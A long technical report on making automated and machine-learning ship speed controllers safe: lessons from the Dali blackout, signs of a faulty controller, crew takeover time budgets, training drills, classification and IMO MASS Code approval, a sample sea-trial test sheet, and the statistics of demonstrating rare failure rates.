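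The transformer breakers did not reconnect automatically either, because the crew had left them in manual mode. In automatic mode, the other transformer would have restored low-voltage power in about 10 seconds instead of 58. The NTSB concluded that this would have given the crew more time but would not have prevented either blackout.

The main engine was in working order but shut down because its electric cooling pumps had stopped. The engine's designer had not called for this shutdown. It came from the rules of the classification society for which the shipyard had originally configured the engine. The crew could have cancelled it only by pressing a button on the bridge within six seconds, in the dark, with many other alarms sounding. If the engine had stayed on, it would have run at about slow ahead until its fuel ran out or the second blackout began. Nobody can know whether that would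 have been enough for the ship to miss the pier.

Restarting the engine was hardly possible in the time available. The cooling pumps were set to restart 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned. After the first blackout, they were due to restart at 01:26:43, about 20 seconds before the generators failed again. After the second, they were due to restart at 01:28:21, when the bow was already out of the channel and less than 200 metres from the bridge. To restart the engine, someone would also have had to move the lever to "stop" and then ahead again.

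The remaining options were no better. The rudder worked again after the first minute but had little effect without the propeller. The bow thruster, a propeller that pushes the bow sideways, had lost its pumps and does little above 5 knots anyway. The nearest tug that answered was 16 minutes away. The bosun could not release the anchor brake at first, but the investigators found that even an immediate release would probably have been too late.

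### Restoring power without repeating the fault

SOLAS regulation 53 covers blackouts on ships with unattended machinery spaces. If a single generator supplies the ship and fails, a standby generator must start and connect automatically. It must have enough capacity for propulsion and steering, and the essential pumps must restart by themselves, one after another if necessary. If several generators share the load and one fails, the others must keep running without overloading.

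These rules deal with the loss of a generator. When the *Dali*'s first blackout began, the generators were working but there was a break between them and the pumps, so another generator would not have helped. Regulation 26 is broader and requires a means to sustain or restore propulsion when any one essential auxiliary fails, including the supply of fuel, oil or cooling water, although the flag state may accept reduced power.

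The speed controller should stay off until someone switches it on, especially after a blackout. Computers and sensors restart at different times, and a speed log may briefly show zero. A controller that was already running could then order more power, as if the ship had stopped, while the engineers were bringing the engine back gently. The stored order should therefore be zero.

### Backups that share a cause

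On the *Dali*, most of the equipment that could have saved the ship depended on the same low-voltage supply as the equipment that failed. The few things that worked had a separate source of fuel or power. The standby generator took over within three seconds of the second blackout because it drew its fuel through different pumps. One steering pump kept running during that blackout because the emergency generator powered it.

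The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, although the rules allow 45. The NTSB thinks this was probably because a switch did not show in time that the damper controlling air flow through the generator's radiator was open. The generator's engine could not start without that signal. A speed controller's fallback would have the same weakness if it had to wait for a diagnostic program to confirm the fault.

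Backups can also fail because nobody has used them. The day before the accident, the ship had two blackouts in port. While restoring power after the first, the electrician switched from the transformer that had been in use for months to the other one, which put the loose wire into service. The flushing pump caused the second blackout in port and failed in the same way at sea the next night.

Under section 7.9 of the MASS Code, safeguards should allow for foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once. A designer can check a speed controller's fallback modes by removing one shared item at a time and listing what is left.

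| What fails | Modes it removes | What the crew have left |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller's computer | None, if the propulsion control system does the holding | All seven |
| The cable from the bridge | Crew-set revolutions and the lever | Hold, then ECR control |
| The propulsion control system | Bridge and ECR control, and possibly the hold | Local control |
| Low-voltage power | Every mode that needs the engine, if its pumps stop | Emergency steering, the anchors and a restart |
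| The only engineer on call falls ill | ECR and local control | Hold, crew-set revolutions and the lever |

The check should then cover pairs of failures that could plausibly happen together. If the bridge cable breaks while the only engineer on call is ill, the officer has only the hold and the emergency stop. A second cable by a different route would solve this, and so would a second engineer on call. In a narrow channel the ship needs both the second cable and an engineer already in the ECR, because at 460 metres a minute there is no time to wake anyone.

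## Recognising a faulty controller and taking over in time

Automatic checks can start a fallback when a signal is lost or two sensors clearly disagree. A controller whose commands are wrong but within its limits does not trigger these checks, so someone has to notice the fault on the ordinary displays and get to working controls before the ship reaches the hazard.

### What a wrong order looks like

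Revolutions, fuel and ship speed normally rise and fall together, so many faults show up as a mismatch between them. On older engines, engineers read the fuel from the position of the fuel rack, the bar that sets how much the fuel pumps deliver. Electronic engines display a fuel index, which is the fuel per injection as a percentage of the full-load amount.

In calm water with a clean hull, the sample ship needs a fuel index of about 71% to turn the propeller at 80 rpm and make 14 knots. The table shows how faults and conditions change these figures.

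| Situation | Displayed rpm | Fuel index | Speed log (knots) | Satellite speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 71% | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Log reads 11% low while the controller holds ship speed | 84 (the cap) | 78% | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| Governor's shaft-speed signal reads 11% low | 80 | 90% | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Head wind, revolutions held | 80 | Above 71% | Below 14 | Same as the log |
| 1.5-knot current against the ship, revolutions held | 80 | 71% | 14.0 | 12.5 |

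A following current of 1.6 knots would produce the same two speeds as the faulty log, but the fuel index distinguishes the two cases. If the ship were making only 13.1 knots through the water at 84 rpm, wind, waves or a fouled hull would have to be slowing it, and the engine would need more fuel than usual to turn the propeller at that rate. An index at the normal 78% means the ship is moving through the water at about 14.7 knots and the log is wrong.

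With the faulty shaft-speed signal, the speed reading looks correct, but the engine is burning as much fuel as it would at 90 rpm. The software is not at fault, and taking manual control with the lever would not help, because the governor would use the same false signal. An engineer can check the shaft speed with a separate sensor or a handheld tachometer.

Repeated small corrections are another sign. If the shaft speed drifts between 79 and 81 rpm every few minutes while the order stays steady, the cause is probably the sea or the governor. If the order itself varies, the cause is the software or one of its inputs, such as a noisy speed log.

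An engineer in the engine control room (ECR) cannot tell whether an order suits the traffic. The officer on the bridge can see that the software is speeding the ship up towards a fishing fleet, but may not see the fuel index swinging as waves load and unload the propeller. Each has only part of the evidence, so whoever notices a change they cannot explain should call the other.

The bridge normally shows the order, the measured revolutions and both speeds, and the ECR shows the fuel index and engine load. These displays often give only the present value, which makes a slow drift very hard to notice. A better display would plot all six values over the last four hours on one page, on the bridge and in the ECR. It should also show the ship's usual fuel index for those revolutions, updated as the hull gets dirtier.

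### How often people notice

These signs follow from the physics of the propeller, but there seems to be no published test of how well engineers spot them. The closest evidence comes from a bridge simulator and a remote engine display.

For *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), researchers at Newcastle University gave 60 navigators a 30-minute watch with the autopilot on. Half were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least a year at sea. After 12.5 minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift, and the autopilot followed it off course by one degree a minute. The main compass display still showed the right heading, but a second gyrocompass and the electronic chart showed the error. An alarm sounded 12.5 minutes after the drift began.

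Only 18 of the 60 noticed the fault, nine of them before the alarm. The fastest took 399 seconds and the slowest 1,005. Only three diagnosed the fault correctly.

Before the watch, each navigator saw one of two five-minute videos. One covered situational awareness, complacency and automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine does without checking it). The other explained autopilots, radar and electronic charts. Fifteen of the 30 navigators who saw the first video noticed the fault, compared with three of the 30 who saw the second.

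That is a large difference for five minutes of training, but the navigators went straight from the video to the simulator, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. It also cannot show how either group would have compared with people who had no training, because every participant saw one of the videos.

Officers might miss a drifting speed log even more often than a drifting compass. Both faults give the software wrong readings, and in both cases another instrument shows the error. But officers can also see a 12-degree turn from the window, while an extra 0.7 knots is hard to see.

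*Advancing maritime technology* (2024) tested 16 marine engineers with an average of about four years of sea experience. Each watched a simulated engine over a video link for four runs of nine and a half minutes and named any abnormal readings aloud. The faults, such as a worn cooling-water pump or a blocked turbocharger filter, lasted two minutes each. One screen showed all the readings, while the other showed the most important ones and required a click to see the rest.

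The engineers detected the pump and filter faults more often and faster on the full screen. On the other screen, they kept clicking, and their attention stayed around the mouse cursor. All of them looked at the relevant indicators during the faults but still missed changes. In the harder runs, some reported the new value correctly without realising that it had changed. This supports plotting the readings over time, so that engineers don't have to remember the old value.

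The engineers in this experiment knew they were looking for faults, which should have made detection easier, but they could not hear or feel the engine as an engineer on board can.

### Too much trust and too little

IMO's definition of situational awareness includes perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An officer may see that the engine is at 80 rpm without knowing that the software is about to slow the ship to avoid arriving early, and so be surprised when the speed drops ten minutes later.

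People who only supervise lose this awareness easily. Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, reports that Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch considers people poor monitors who turn to other things when they have too little to do. Asking them how aware they are may not reveal the problem. In the Newcastle experiment, the navigators who missed the fault scored slightly higher on questions about their ship and the traffic than those who noticed it, although the difference was not statistically significant.

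Seafarers' trust also depends on the type of automation. More than 8,000 bridge officers on Norwegian ships answered a survey reported in Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*. They had great trust in autopilots but did not believe that autonomous ships would make shipping safer. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes written answers from 1,009 captains and mates. Researchers identified 12 safety concerns in these answers, including how such ships would handle emergencies and whether seafarers would keep their skills.

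Both surveys record opinions about navigation rather than behaviour in an engine room. Crews could take either attitude towards a speed controller. After months without trouble, they may treat it like an autopilot and stop checking it. A crew who see it as a step towards replacing them may switch it off whenever they can, which wastes fuel and leaves them with little experience of how it normally behaves.

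The aim is for crews to trust the software in the conditions where it has proved reliable. Owners can help by showing crews its record on their own ship, such as how often it disengaged and which sensor caused it to.

### Measured takeover times

Most of the precise measurements of takeover time come from studies of car drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, and tended to be slower when they were doing another task, especially a mentally demanding one. Distraction probably also slows an officer doing paperwork beside the lever, but the times do not apply to an engineer asleep several decks away.

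Takeovers take longer on the water. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early results from highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios.

Utne and co-authors (2024) tested gamers and navigators as remote operators in a simulator. Participants monitored one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes and then had 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without a decision support system. According to Christensen and colleagues, performance was worse with three vessels than with one. Less time also affected the outcome, and this effect was worse without decision support.

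Only one of these sources deals with people who have to travel to the controls. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 masters in 2025 about being called to the bridge. The masters said that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to arrive and understand the situation, though a few needed up to ten. For routine calls, the average was 6.1 minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

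The researchers compare this arrangement to an unattended machinery space, where the duty engineer may also be resting. But the masters were estimating from memory, and a master's cabin is usually close to the bridge. No one seems to have published measurements of how long a sleeping duty engineer takes to reach the ECR and understand a propulsion fault.

### A time budget for 02:00

An owner can still estimate the total time needed to take over. Suppose the sample ship's software starts giving wrong orders at night. The officer eventually notices and moves the lever, but the handover fails. The resulting alarm calls the duty engineer, who has to take control in the engine control room (ECR).

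| Stage | Quick (minutes) | Slow (minutes) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 | 17 | Fastest and slowest navigators who noticed the drifting compass |
| Alarm | 1 | 1 | Time to try the lever and trigger the alarm |
| Waking | 1 | 5 | In the slow case, the duty engineer sleeps through the alarm, and the engineers' alarm wakes the others after four minutes |
| Reaching the ECR | 6 | 9 | Assumed time to dress and go below |
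| Understanding | 3 | 6 | Assumed, allowing for someone who has just woken up |
| Acting | 5 | 10 | Assumed time to transfer control, reduce the revolutions and let the ship slow |
| Total | 23 | 48 | |

Even the slow figure is optimistic, because 70% of the navigators never noticed the fault. An automatic check that detected it at once would cut the totals to 16 and 31 minutes.

The operational design domain (ODD) gives at least an hour's warning of shallow water, which is enough for even the slow takeover. For traffic it gives only 30 minutes, which is enough for the quick takeover but not the slow one. If the radar detects a fast-closing vessel only at 4 miles, the ship may have less than nine minutes, which is too little for either takeover, and the officer might have to use the emergency stop.

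This gives a way to test section 8.7.4 of IMO's MASS Code, which calls for "ample time and sufficient information" for people to understand the situation and take control, but gives no number. At a minimum, the slow total should fit within the time the hazard allows, and "ample" implies some margin beyond that. In their most stressful calls, the masters recalled needing 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1, about 2.6 times as long. If the engineer's quick time of 16 minutes after the alarm needed the same margin, the ship would need about 42 minutes' warning, and the 30-minute traffic limit would not be ample when the takeover depends on a sleeping engineer.

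The cheapest improvement is automatic fault detection. The alarm system could compare the revolutions, fuel index and log speed with the ship's normal pattern, and alert the officer if they deviate from it for several minutes. A current would not cause a false alarm, as it could if the system used satellite speed.

With automatic detection and an engineer already in the ECR, the slow total falls to 17 minutes. Keeping an engineer there means an extra watch for the engineers, so it makes sense mainly in busy waters. For the open sea, the owner could add an independent way to control the engine from the bridge, so that a failed lever does not require an engineer.

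Whether the engineer receives "sufficient information" should also be tested. In their most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the watch officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms that way. The officer should therefore telephone the engineer as well as relying on the alarm, and say what the engine is doing, what happened when the lever moved, what lies ahead and how many minutes remain. The UK consultation draft *Work on machinery and power systems* (2019) already includes an instruction for seafarers to report to the duty deck officer before entering an unmanned machinery space, and the engineer can do this during the same call.

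Owners should replace the assumed times with measurements from their own ships. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already requires them to know one of these times, because it ties the engineers' assistance alarm to the time an engineer needs to reach the control centre from the accommodation or machinery spaces. The measurements are also useful in the risk assessment. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* that EMSA's risk assessment tool includes response time and workload in its assessment of how well remote operators can prevent an accident.

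### Can the software explain itself?

An explanation of the controller's decisions might shorten the detection and understanding stages. Section 10.4 of the MASS Code calls for all of the software's decisions to be explainable, and section 10.7 calls for people to be able to check the software's accuracy at any time.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships. Zhang et al. argue that operators can better judge how far to trust a decision when they can see the reasons for it. To make takeovers faster, they propose a display that adjusts its explanations to the operator's workload.

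No published study seems to have tested whether explanations help crews take over propulsion. The experiment with remote operators suggests that decision support helps when time is short, but advice on what to do is different from an explanation of why the software acted.

Christensen and colleagues built a system in which an AI model uses a camera image to choose a cautious manoeuvre and gives a brief reason. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds scored almost as well on scene understanding as slower ones. The tests measured the models' understanding and choices, so they do not show whether the reasons helped an operator.

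An explanation can also make a wrong order more convincing. With the faulty log, "Speeding up to hold 14 knots" sounds sensible, but "Log 13.1, satellite 14.7. Speeding up to reach 14.0 by log" lets the officer see that the two speeds differ. The display should take these figures directly from the inputs the controller used, because a language model asked to explain the order afterwards could give a plausible but unrelated reason. The figures should also stay visible, since hiding readings behind a click made faults harder for the engineers to spot.

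### Training and routines that keep takeover possible

People need practice at jobs the automation normally does. Karimpour and Figari, in *Maritime Education and Training*, trained 14 students to connect a generator to a ship's electrical supply by hand after the automatic system failed, and report that the students became faster and better at diagnosing faults. *Manual marine generator synchronisation under automation failure* (Karimpour, Figari and Martelli, 2026) tested 31 cadets and students on the same task and found that measuring situational awareness can reveal weaknesses that an ordinary checklist may miss.

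These experiments took place in engine-room simulators, which are closer to propulsion control than a car or a ship's bridge is. But the participants were students and cadets who knew they had a task to perform. The results support practising manual control, but they provide little evidence of how an experienced engineer performs at 02:00.

Karimpour and Figari also point out that airline pilots take simulator tests every 6 to 12 months, while seafarers have no regular equivalent. That interval is a reasonable starting point for ships, although nobody has shown that it suits engineers. A practical programme for the sample ship might be:

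| Routine | Frequency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three watch officers sets the speed by lever for one four-hour watch | Weekly | Fuel, and some attention |
| The crew transfer control to the ECR and back | Monthly | About half an hour for an officer and an engineer |
| Engineers run the engine from the local stand in open water | Every three months, with each engineer taking a turn at least once a year | About an hour for two engineers and the officer |
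| The duty engineer answers a timed call from the accommodation | Every three months, during the day | A few minutes |

The manual watches use little extra fuel. If the ship burns 30 tonnes a day and the software saves 3%, the 12 hours of manual running each week use about 0.45 tonnes more, or 0.2% of the week's fuel. During these watches, the officers keep practising with the lever and learn how the ship normally responds.

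The drills take more of the crew's time, and changing control positions carries some risk. The crew should hold the drills in open water, with no traffic nearby and the master's agreement. Calling the engineer during the day avoids disturbing anyone's sleep, but the owner then has to add time for waking when using the measured response time in the time budget. If a remote operations centre is involved, the MASS Code also calls for joint drills between its operators and the crew.

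The five-minute video on complacency and automation bias is short enough to repeat regularly. The Code also calls for watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive. One suitable duty is to compare the revolutions, fuel index and two speeds every hour and predict the software's next order before looking at it. A form on which the officer only ticks "controller normal" would add paperwork without requiring any thought.

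Handover notes help the next watch recognise a change. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* includes a checklist that covers unavailable machinery, safety systems, inhibited alarms and the chief engineer's instructions. For a speed controller, the officers and engineers should add:

- whether the software is on, and what it is holding;
- the normal fuel index and ship speed at the present revolutions;
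- any doubtful sensor or active limiter;
- when anyone last disengaged the software, and what they saw if they chose to record it;
- the next expected speed change or ODD limit.

A complete note might read: "On, holding 14 knots. 80 rpm, fuel 71%, log and satellite both 14.0. Log cleaned yesterday. Off from 01:10 to 03:00, order kept changing. Depth limit about 06:30." An officer who later finds the engine at 84 rpm and the log reading 13.1 can compare those figures with the note.

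The master's standing orders should also say that anyone in charge of a watch may disengage the software without having to justify it, so that nobody loses time looking for proof of a fault. If there was no fault and the officer leaves the software off for a whole watch, the ship wastes about 0.15 tonnes of fuel.

If officers disengage the software every night, the owner could lose most of the savings. The master should then ask the officers what they are seeing and pass their answers to the supplier, because several officers rejecting the same kind of order may have found a fault that the automatic checks miss.

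## Testing and approving the arrangements

The most direct way to test a safeguard is to cause the failure it should handle and watch what happens. The owner arranges these tests, and a surveyor from the classification society witnesses the important ones. The rules specify in detail who must test and when, but set very few pass marks, so the owner, supplier and surveyor have to agree on most of the numbers themselves.

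### Which category the software falls into

The classification societies' common rule for ship software is unified requirement (UR) E22. The current revision, IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), applies to ships contracted for construction since July 2024, and owners of other ships can use it as guidance. It sorts systems by what happens if they fail:

- Category I failures will not lead to danger. Fuel monitoring is an example.
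- Category II failures could eventually lead to danger. Examples include the alarm and safety systems for propulsion machinery.
- Category III failures could lead to danger immediately. Propulsion control and steering control are examples.

UR E22's examples do not include a speed controller. Putting one in Category I would be a mistake, even if the supplier presents it as a fuel-saving tool, because a wrong order can endanger the ship within minutes and UR E22 requires no factory test or surveyor for that category. The choice between Categories II and III matters less because both require the same witnessed tests, though Category III has stricter rules on data links, including a general ban on wireless ones. The category depends on the ship, and the classification society can ask for a risk assessment to decide it.

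UR E22 excludes navigation systems that SOLAS already covers. If one product controls both steering and speed, the owner should ask the classification society which rule covers each part, or the connection between them may go untested.

### From the drawings to the open sea

**Document review** comes first because changes cost least while the design is still on paper. The reviewer checks the hazard analysis, the power supplies, the connections to other systems and the list of failures with the response to each. It is also worth tracing the lever's order and the software's order across the drawings to find the first cable, power supply or computer they share.

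**The factory test** normally uses the ship's own software on the hardware that will go on board. The society approves the test programme beforehand, and the test report lists every software version. On a retrofit, the propulsion control system is already at sea, so the supplier may have to test the speed controller against a replica, which requires the society's agreement.

**Hardware-in-the-loop simulation** connects the real control computers to a computer model of the engine, propeller and sea. ABS's *Guide for Software Systems Verification* concentrates on this method and also covers retrofits and upgrades. Testers can simulate a gale, make a sensor fail at the worst moment and repeat the test hundreds of times. But the simulator reproduces only the conditions its builders included. The smoke limiter would have passed if they had assumed, as its designers did, that the cylinders contained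 ordinary air.

**The harbour test** adds the ship's real cables, alarms and cabins. A moored ship can use very little engine power, so this stage suits tests of alarm routing, power supplies, network faults and transfers of control.

The sea trial is the first test with the real engine under load and the hull moving. UR E22 also calls for testing the connected systems together, including how each responds when another fails.

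Periodic surveys check that the arrangement still works. Under UR E22, the classification society generally examines the records of software changes at the annual survey. An owner can add a few of the sea-trial tests to each annual survey, so that all of them are repeated before the ship's certificates need renewal.

### A sample trial sheet

The sheet below is for the sample ship. Its times and tolerances are illustrative, except the 45 seconds for emergency power, which comes from the existing rules. The rules also require the alarms in tests 6 and 7 and the held thrust in test 7.

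| Test | Method | Pass criterion | What a pass proves | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lever takeover | With the software holding 84 rpm, the top of its band, the officer pulls the lever to half ahead. Repeat from each bridge wing | Display shows "LEVER" within 1 second; revolutions start to fall within 5 | The lever works without the software's cooperation | Whether an officer would notice the need |
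| 2. Power loss | Switch off the controller's computer at 80 rpm | Shaft stays within 1 rpm; one alarm within 5 seconds; lever works | The hold does not depend on the controller | A computer that has power but has stopped working |
| 3. Frozen program | Stop the program but leave the computer and network on | The old order lapses within 10 seconds and the hold begins | The propulsion control system checks that orders are fresh | A program that keeps renewing a wrong order |
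| 4. Frozen sensor | Feed the controller a constant log speed of 14.0 knots | Warning within 60 seconds; revolutions held | The controller notices a reading that never changes | A stuck reading that still flickers |
| 5. False sensor | Feed it a log speed 11% too low | Order rises by at most 1 rpm a minute and stops at 84; mismatch alert within 10 minutes | The cap and the fuel comparison both work | Smaller errors, or two false sensors that agree |
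| 6. Network loss | Unplug the controller's link. Separately, flood it with traffic | Hold and alarm within 5 seconds; lever unaffected | A network fault cannot block the lever | Corrupted messages that look valid |
| 7. Local control | Disable the remote control system at 60 rpm | Alarm sounds and thrust holds; an engineer changes the revolutions from the local stand within 5 minutes | The engine can run without remote control | A sleeping engineer, or failed engine control units |
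| 8. Refusal to re-engage | After a takeover, restart the computer, return the lever to its old position, and pass control to the ECR and back. Then try to switch the software on with the log disconnected | Software stays off every time | These events cannot restore it | Events nobody thought of |
| 9. Unanswered alarm | Simulate hot cooling water and let nobody acknowledge the alarm | Sounds at once on the bridge and in the duty engineer's cabin; engineers' alarm after 4 minutes | The alarm reaches the right places | Whether people wake up and respond correctly |
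| 10. Blackout | Disconnect the only running generator. Repeat with the standby generator blocked | First run: standby generator and pumps restart. Second run: emergency power within 45 seconds. Controller stays off both times, with a stored order of zero | Power returns without a surprise speed order | A second blackout, or a break between generators and pumps, as on the *Dali* |

Tests 7 and 10 are the most dangerous because they deliberately take away control or power. The crew should run as much of them as possible in harbour first, then run them in open water with an engineer beside the engine and the anchors ready.

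The ship's own officers and engineers should operate the controls during the tests, because a supplier's technician knows which fault is coming. A ship could still pass all ten tests with the same weakness as the *Seastreak Wall Street*, where every component worked but the captain was mistaken about which mode the controls were in. An eleventh test could check for this by having someone set the controls to a randomly chosen mode and then asking an officer who has not been told the mode to slow the ship. If officers hesitate or move the wrong control, the display should be improved.

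After a failed test, the supplier makes the correction, and the crew repeat that test and every other test that involves the changed part.

### What ABS and DNV ask for

ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) are mandatory for ABS-classed ships with a permanently installed autonomous function, meaning one that monitors, analyses, decides and acts. By that definition, software that chooses the speed itself is autonomous, but a device that holds the revolutions the crew chose is automation. ABS treats an autopilot as ordinary automation too, because it follows predetermined orders. It counts semi-autonomous functions, in which people share the decisions or actions, as autonomous.

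The ship's class notation, a label on its certificate, records the autonomous function and how closely people supervise it. For example, AUTONOMOUS (PRP, OP2) means a propulsion function that someone on board checks at set intervals. The person supervising must be able to regain control at all times, and the risk assessment must cover what happens if they can't.

Supervision also affects how much evidence ABS requires. If someone on board supervises continuously, the risk level is low, even for a propulsion function whose failure could be immediately dangerous. If that person checks only at intervals, the level rises to medium, and the supplier must meet the documentation requirements for a Category III computer system instead of Category II.

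This gives owners a reason to claim continuous supervision. On a long ocean passage, the officer also has to keep a lookout and do other work, so "periodic supervision" is usually more accurate. The Newcastle simulator experiment suggests that even continuous attention is weak protection.

ABS is more specific than UR E22 about learned models. UR E22 does not mention machine learning, and its minimum software checks cover only a program's inputs and outputs. ABS asks for the sources and quality of the data, the model's acceptance criteria and results, its operating limits and a record of its versions. The supplier must also plan how to monitor the model in service and when to retrain it. With these documents, a reviewer can ask, for instance, how many hours of data were recorded in waves above two metres.

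DNV's equivalent is a family of notations called Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS), available since January 2025 for navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. Each notation also indicates the mode (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy) and whether control is on board, ashore or both. DNV allows different modes for different parts of a voyage, which suits a controller that runs only in open water.

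The notations build on DNV's guideline CG-0264, first published in 2018, which describes two processes. Technology qualification examines a new system, while concept qualification examines the whole plan for operating the ship and needs the flag state's final approval. Much of the guideline concerns moving work off the ship. An earlier edition, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), includes the example of an engineering watch kept entirely from shore. An owner with a full crew would use only part of the guideline.

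Experience with large ships is also limited. DNV reports that it has verified concepts for vessels from 7 to 78 metres long, while the *Dali* measured 300 metres. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for DNV, write that case-by-case approvals have led to inconsistent interpretations of what is safe enough. They are presenting AROS as the remedy, but the classification societies take a similar position jointly through IACS. Its *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* argues that nobody can clearly define or properly carry out verification without specific hardware and software requirements.

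### What HyperPilot's type approval covered

In June 2024, DNV type-approved HyperPilot, which automatically adjusts the speed sent to a propulsion control system. It was DNV's first type approval for such a system. According to DeepSea Technologies, the certificate verifies that HyperPilot meets the relevant international standards and DNV's classification rules. The announcement does not mention approval of Pythia, the planning software that contains most of the machine learning.

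Full-scale trials were due to begin in the third quarter of 2024, after the approval. The certificate was therefore evidence about the design and its standard functions, issued before the product had a record of use at sea.

A type approval also cannot show how the product behaves on a particular ship. It does not cover where the installer ran the cables, whether the cap was set to 84 rpm or 94, which cabin the alarm reaches, or how accurate the speed log is. IACS therefore normally still requires a certificate for each ship's system.

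DNV's *Type Approval Certificate* (2026) for Kongsberg's AutoChief 600, a propulsion control system, requires separate documents and a factory test for each delivery. When the system connects to others, the supplier must also analyse the effects of single failures, and the connected equipment must be tested on board. The list of equipment that may connect includes autopilots and track control systems but does not name speed controllers, so an owner who plans to connect one should ask DNV whether the approval covers it.

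### Approval under the MASS Code

For ships within its scope, IMO's Code sets out five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The owner or another "submitter" agrees the evaluation criteria with the flag state. The two sides have to turn the basic standard, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, into measurable tests.

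The second step produces a verification and validation plan. It should cover wrong and unexpected inputs, their order and timing, the response to faults, and the fallback states. The tests should not add hazards.

Under annex 1, simulation may form part of the testing but "should not replace full-scale testing". The Code recommends simulating first. Tests on a rig can show that the takeover logic works in many situations, and the full-scale test on the ship can then show that the installer connected the lever to the right terminals.

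During the testing step, a ship can start operating under a provisional certificate for a limited period and in a limited area. The flag state first has to accept the results of the individual system tests and any simulations. The ship also needs extra safeguards during this time, such as an engineer in the engine control room whenever the software is running.

Section 9.10 calls for systems to store their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what the ship did, including automated decisions. For a learned model, that means keeping its inputs, its orders and its version number. Thirty days may be enough after an accident, when someone secures the data promptly, but it is too short for an annual survey because the surveyor would see only about 8% of the year.

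Keeping more data takes little storage. Six values recorded every second for a year come to about 190 million numbers, or roughly 1.5 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Owners should keep at least the orders, readings, alerts and mode changes from one annual survey to the next.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

A learned model may behave well in every trial and still give a dangerous order once in a thousand voyages. Simple statistics show how much a clean record can prove. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record is given by:

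(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule also applies to time in service. A "ship-year" in the table means one year of running with the software on.

| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 10 lever takeovers at sea | About 1 in 4 (the 3/n shortcut gives 30%, the exact formula 26%) |
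| 3,000 takeovers on a test rig | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 ship-year | 3 a year |
| 40 ship-years | 1 every 13 years on each ship |
| 300 ship-years | 1 every 100 years on each ship |

A year without a dangerous order is still compatible with an average of three a year. A fleet of 40 ships would need seven and a half years without a failure to support a claim of at most one per ship per century. A single failure in that time would raise the upper limit by more than half, from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of ship-years observed.

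The evidence is usually weaker than the table suggests, because the trials are not independent. A thousand calm hours on the same route resemble one another and provide little information about how the software would perform in a gale. Failures can also go uncounted. If the software speeds up near another vessel and nothing happens, the officer may not notice and the log will show no failure. To count such cases, someone has to compare the software's orders with the traffic and depth at the time.

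These figures are the strongest reason to keep the limits and the takeover simple. A test rig can run 3,000 two-minute takeovers in just over four days, varying the revolutions, load and type of fault. The 84 rpm cap also reduces how reliable the model must be shown to be. Suppose the model gives three excessive orders a year, the cap fails to stop one in 1,000, and the two failures are independent. An excessive order then reaches the engine about once in 330 years.

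The ship still relies on the officer to notice a moderate order that is wrong for the traffic. Of the Newcastle navigators, 70% missed the compass drift. If officers missed the same share of these orders, and there were three a year, about two would go unnoticed. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that giving the model more sea time is a poor substitute for keeping it away from traffic.

### When an update needs new tests

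UR E22 makes the owner responsible for coordinating software changes once the ship is in service, unless the owner appoints someone else. Before each change, an impact analysis is used to decide which tests to repeat. Afterwards, the crew or supplier checks on board that the new function works and that nothing else has got worse. The previous version must remain available in case the change fails.

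Retraining changes the numbers that determine a model's orders, though it can look like a minor update because the program and the screens may stay the same. IACS counts even a changed setting as a change to manage, so a retrained model counts too.

The table gives a reasonable minimum for the sample ship.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New speed plan within the approved limits | None; the captain accepts or rejects it |
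| Security patch for the controller's computer | Tests 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 |
| Retrained model with the same inputs and limits | All simulations and tests 4 and 5, then a few watches with the output disconnected |
| New sensor, wider speed band or wider operational design domain | Hazard analysis, simulations and every test the change affects, including at sea |
| New takeover logic or propulsion control software | The whole sheet |

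The classification society and flag state may require further approval or surveys when a system changes. DNV has to approve major software changes to the AutoChief 600 before anyone installs them on board. ABS wants to review modifications to approved systems. Under the MASS Code, an extra survey should follow a major update that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of any software system.

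Retraining also affects the statistics, because the old model's clean record does not count as evidence for the new one. If a supplier updated the model every month on 40 ships, each version would run for only 3.3 ship-years. Even if a version gave no dangerous orders in that time, its true rate could still be almost one per ship per year, and the supplier could never show that it was lower.

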